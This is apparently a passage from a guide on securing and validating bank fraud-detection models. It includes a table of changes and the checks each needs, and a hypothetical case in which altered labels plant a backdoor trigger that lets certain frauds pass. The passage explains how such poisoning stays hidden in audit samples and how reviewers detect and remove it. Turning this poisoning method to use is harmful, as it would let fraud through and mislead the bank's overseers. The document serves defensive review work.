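Validators and security reviewers worry about different changes. According to *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, a fundamental change to a model's structure or training technique may need an in-depth revalidation, while retraining on recent data may need only a performance check. For security, retraining on recent data is among the most dangerous changes because the model learns from new labels.

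ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard on AI security. According to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, organisations following it should treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security measures. The table is a proposal for a model at the full level of review.

| Change | Security checks to repeat | Validation to repeat |
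|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining on new data | New labels and records, model file, tests for hidden behaviour | Performance |
| Automatic retraining | The same, with automatic limits on each run and a person checking samples | Performance on each run, with a fuller check on a schedule |
| New supplier of data or labels | Full data examination for that source | Data quality and performance |
| New training code or settings | Changed lines, a retraining run from the recorded inputs | In depth if the method changes, otherwise performance |
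| Package update | Digests, vulnerability scan, comparison with a model trained on the old packages | Short performance test |
| New version of the text encoder | Complete intake procedure, tests of the retrained classifier | Performance, and any design choice that depends on the encoder |
| Converted or compressed file | File inspection, comparison of outputs, tests for hidden behaviour | Performance of the new file |
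| New fraud threshold, same model | Who approved it, digest of the configuration | Performance at the new threshold |
| New people with write access | Permissions and logs | None |
| Break-in at a supplier or on a training machine | Everything the intruder could have changed | Repeat if any file changes |

Fraud models often need frequent updates because criminals change their methods. MAS found that some banks update such models automatically and call them "dynamic AI". These banks have to justify the practice and define what can change without approval. For example, a system may retrain the model on recent data but not alter its structure or settings. The banks also add data checks and set stricter monitoring limits. According to the Financial Stability Board, firms also alert the relevant people to each update.

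A security reviewer would add checks that block the release of a new model, for example if the code or packages have changed, if one labeller's fraud rate has moved sharply, or if the new model misses frauds that the last reviewed version caught. The payment system would then keep using the reviewed version until someone had investigated.

Small changes can also add up. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* applies its expectations for model changes to automatic recalibration, and KPMG (2023) notes that those expectations cover the changes taken together. Suppose an accomplice alters ten labels in each monthly batch of 20,000, and auditors relabel 1,000 from each batch. Each sample would contain half an altered label on average, which nobody would notice among about 20 ordinary mistakes. Over a year, the combined samples would contain about six altered labels.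 If all six were frauds marked legitimate under the same account, the reviewers would have good reason to investigate.

Reviewers should combine their audits and compare each new version of the model with both last month's version and the last fully reviewed one. Version control lets the bank restore an earlier model, but last month's may contain the same poison, so the bank should keep the fully reviewed version ready for use.

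Singapore's new guidelines give firms some time to build such controls, since the life-cycle requirements apply from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Firms can start from a toolkit that a consortium of 24 firms helped produce in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority published AI risk management operationalisation handbook supplemented by case studies*.

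### The fraud model reaches validation

At the hypothetical bank, auditors check 1,000 labels and find five frauds marked legitimate, all under one labeller's account. They then relabel all 2,000 transactions from that account and catch 93 of the 100 altered labels. They miss the other seven because those frauds look legitimate.

The 93 fraudulent transactions share an unusual combination of merchant type, amount and time. A search of the training data finds that 120 of the 2,000,000 rows have this combination. Twenty are scattered across the bank's own records, as expected for a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 transactions. The other 100 all came through the same labeller's account. They are the original 93 and seven that the auditors missed, which customer disputes confirm were also fraud.

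The reviewers return the model and preserve the original label file for the incident team, which has to find out whether the labeller made the changes or someone else used the account. The developers remove the 100 rows instead of correcting their labels. The gang made those purchases to plant the trigger, so with correct labels the rows would teach the model that the combination almost always means fraud, and it might then block honest customers. The developers also replace the account's other 1,900 labels with the auditors' versions.

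The bank retrains the classifier on the remaining 1,999,900 rows, on a clean machine and with a seed chosen by the training system. The reviewers read the few lines of code that exclude the 100 rows, then repeat the trigger test on the 1,000 altered frauds. The new model catches 860, compared with 20 for the old model and 850 for the model trained without the processor's labels. The ordinary test score will barely change, so only the trigger test shows that the correction worked.

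The auditors also relabel 1,000 of the 18,000 transactions from the other nine labellers. They find about 20 mistakes, with no pattern by person, merchant or direction. If these are all honest mistakes, another 53 or more altered labels are unlikely to remain, because a sample this size would miss that many less than 5% of the time. A smaller number could still be present, so the reviewers list this under remaining risk.

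The new manifest has new digests for the labels, training table, code and model, while those for the test set and converted encoder are unchanged. The reviewers pass the model with two conditions. The processor must sign each future label file as it leaves the labelling tool. For the first six months, the payment system must send any transaction with the gang's combination to a person, which means about ten checks a day at a million payments a day.

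A senior manager outside the fraud team accepts the remaining risk, and two reviewers sign the record. The validators compute the digests of the files they received, confirm that they match, and begin their tests.
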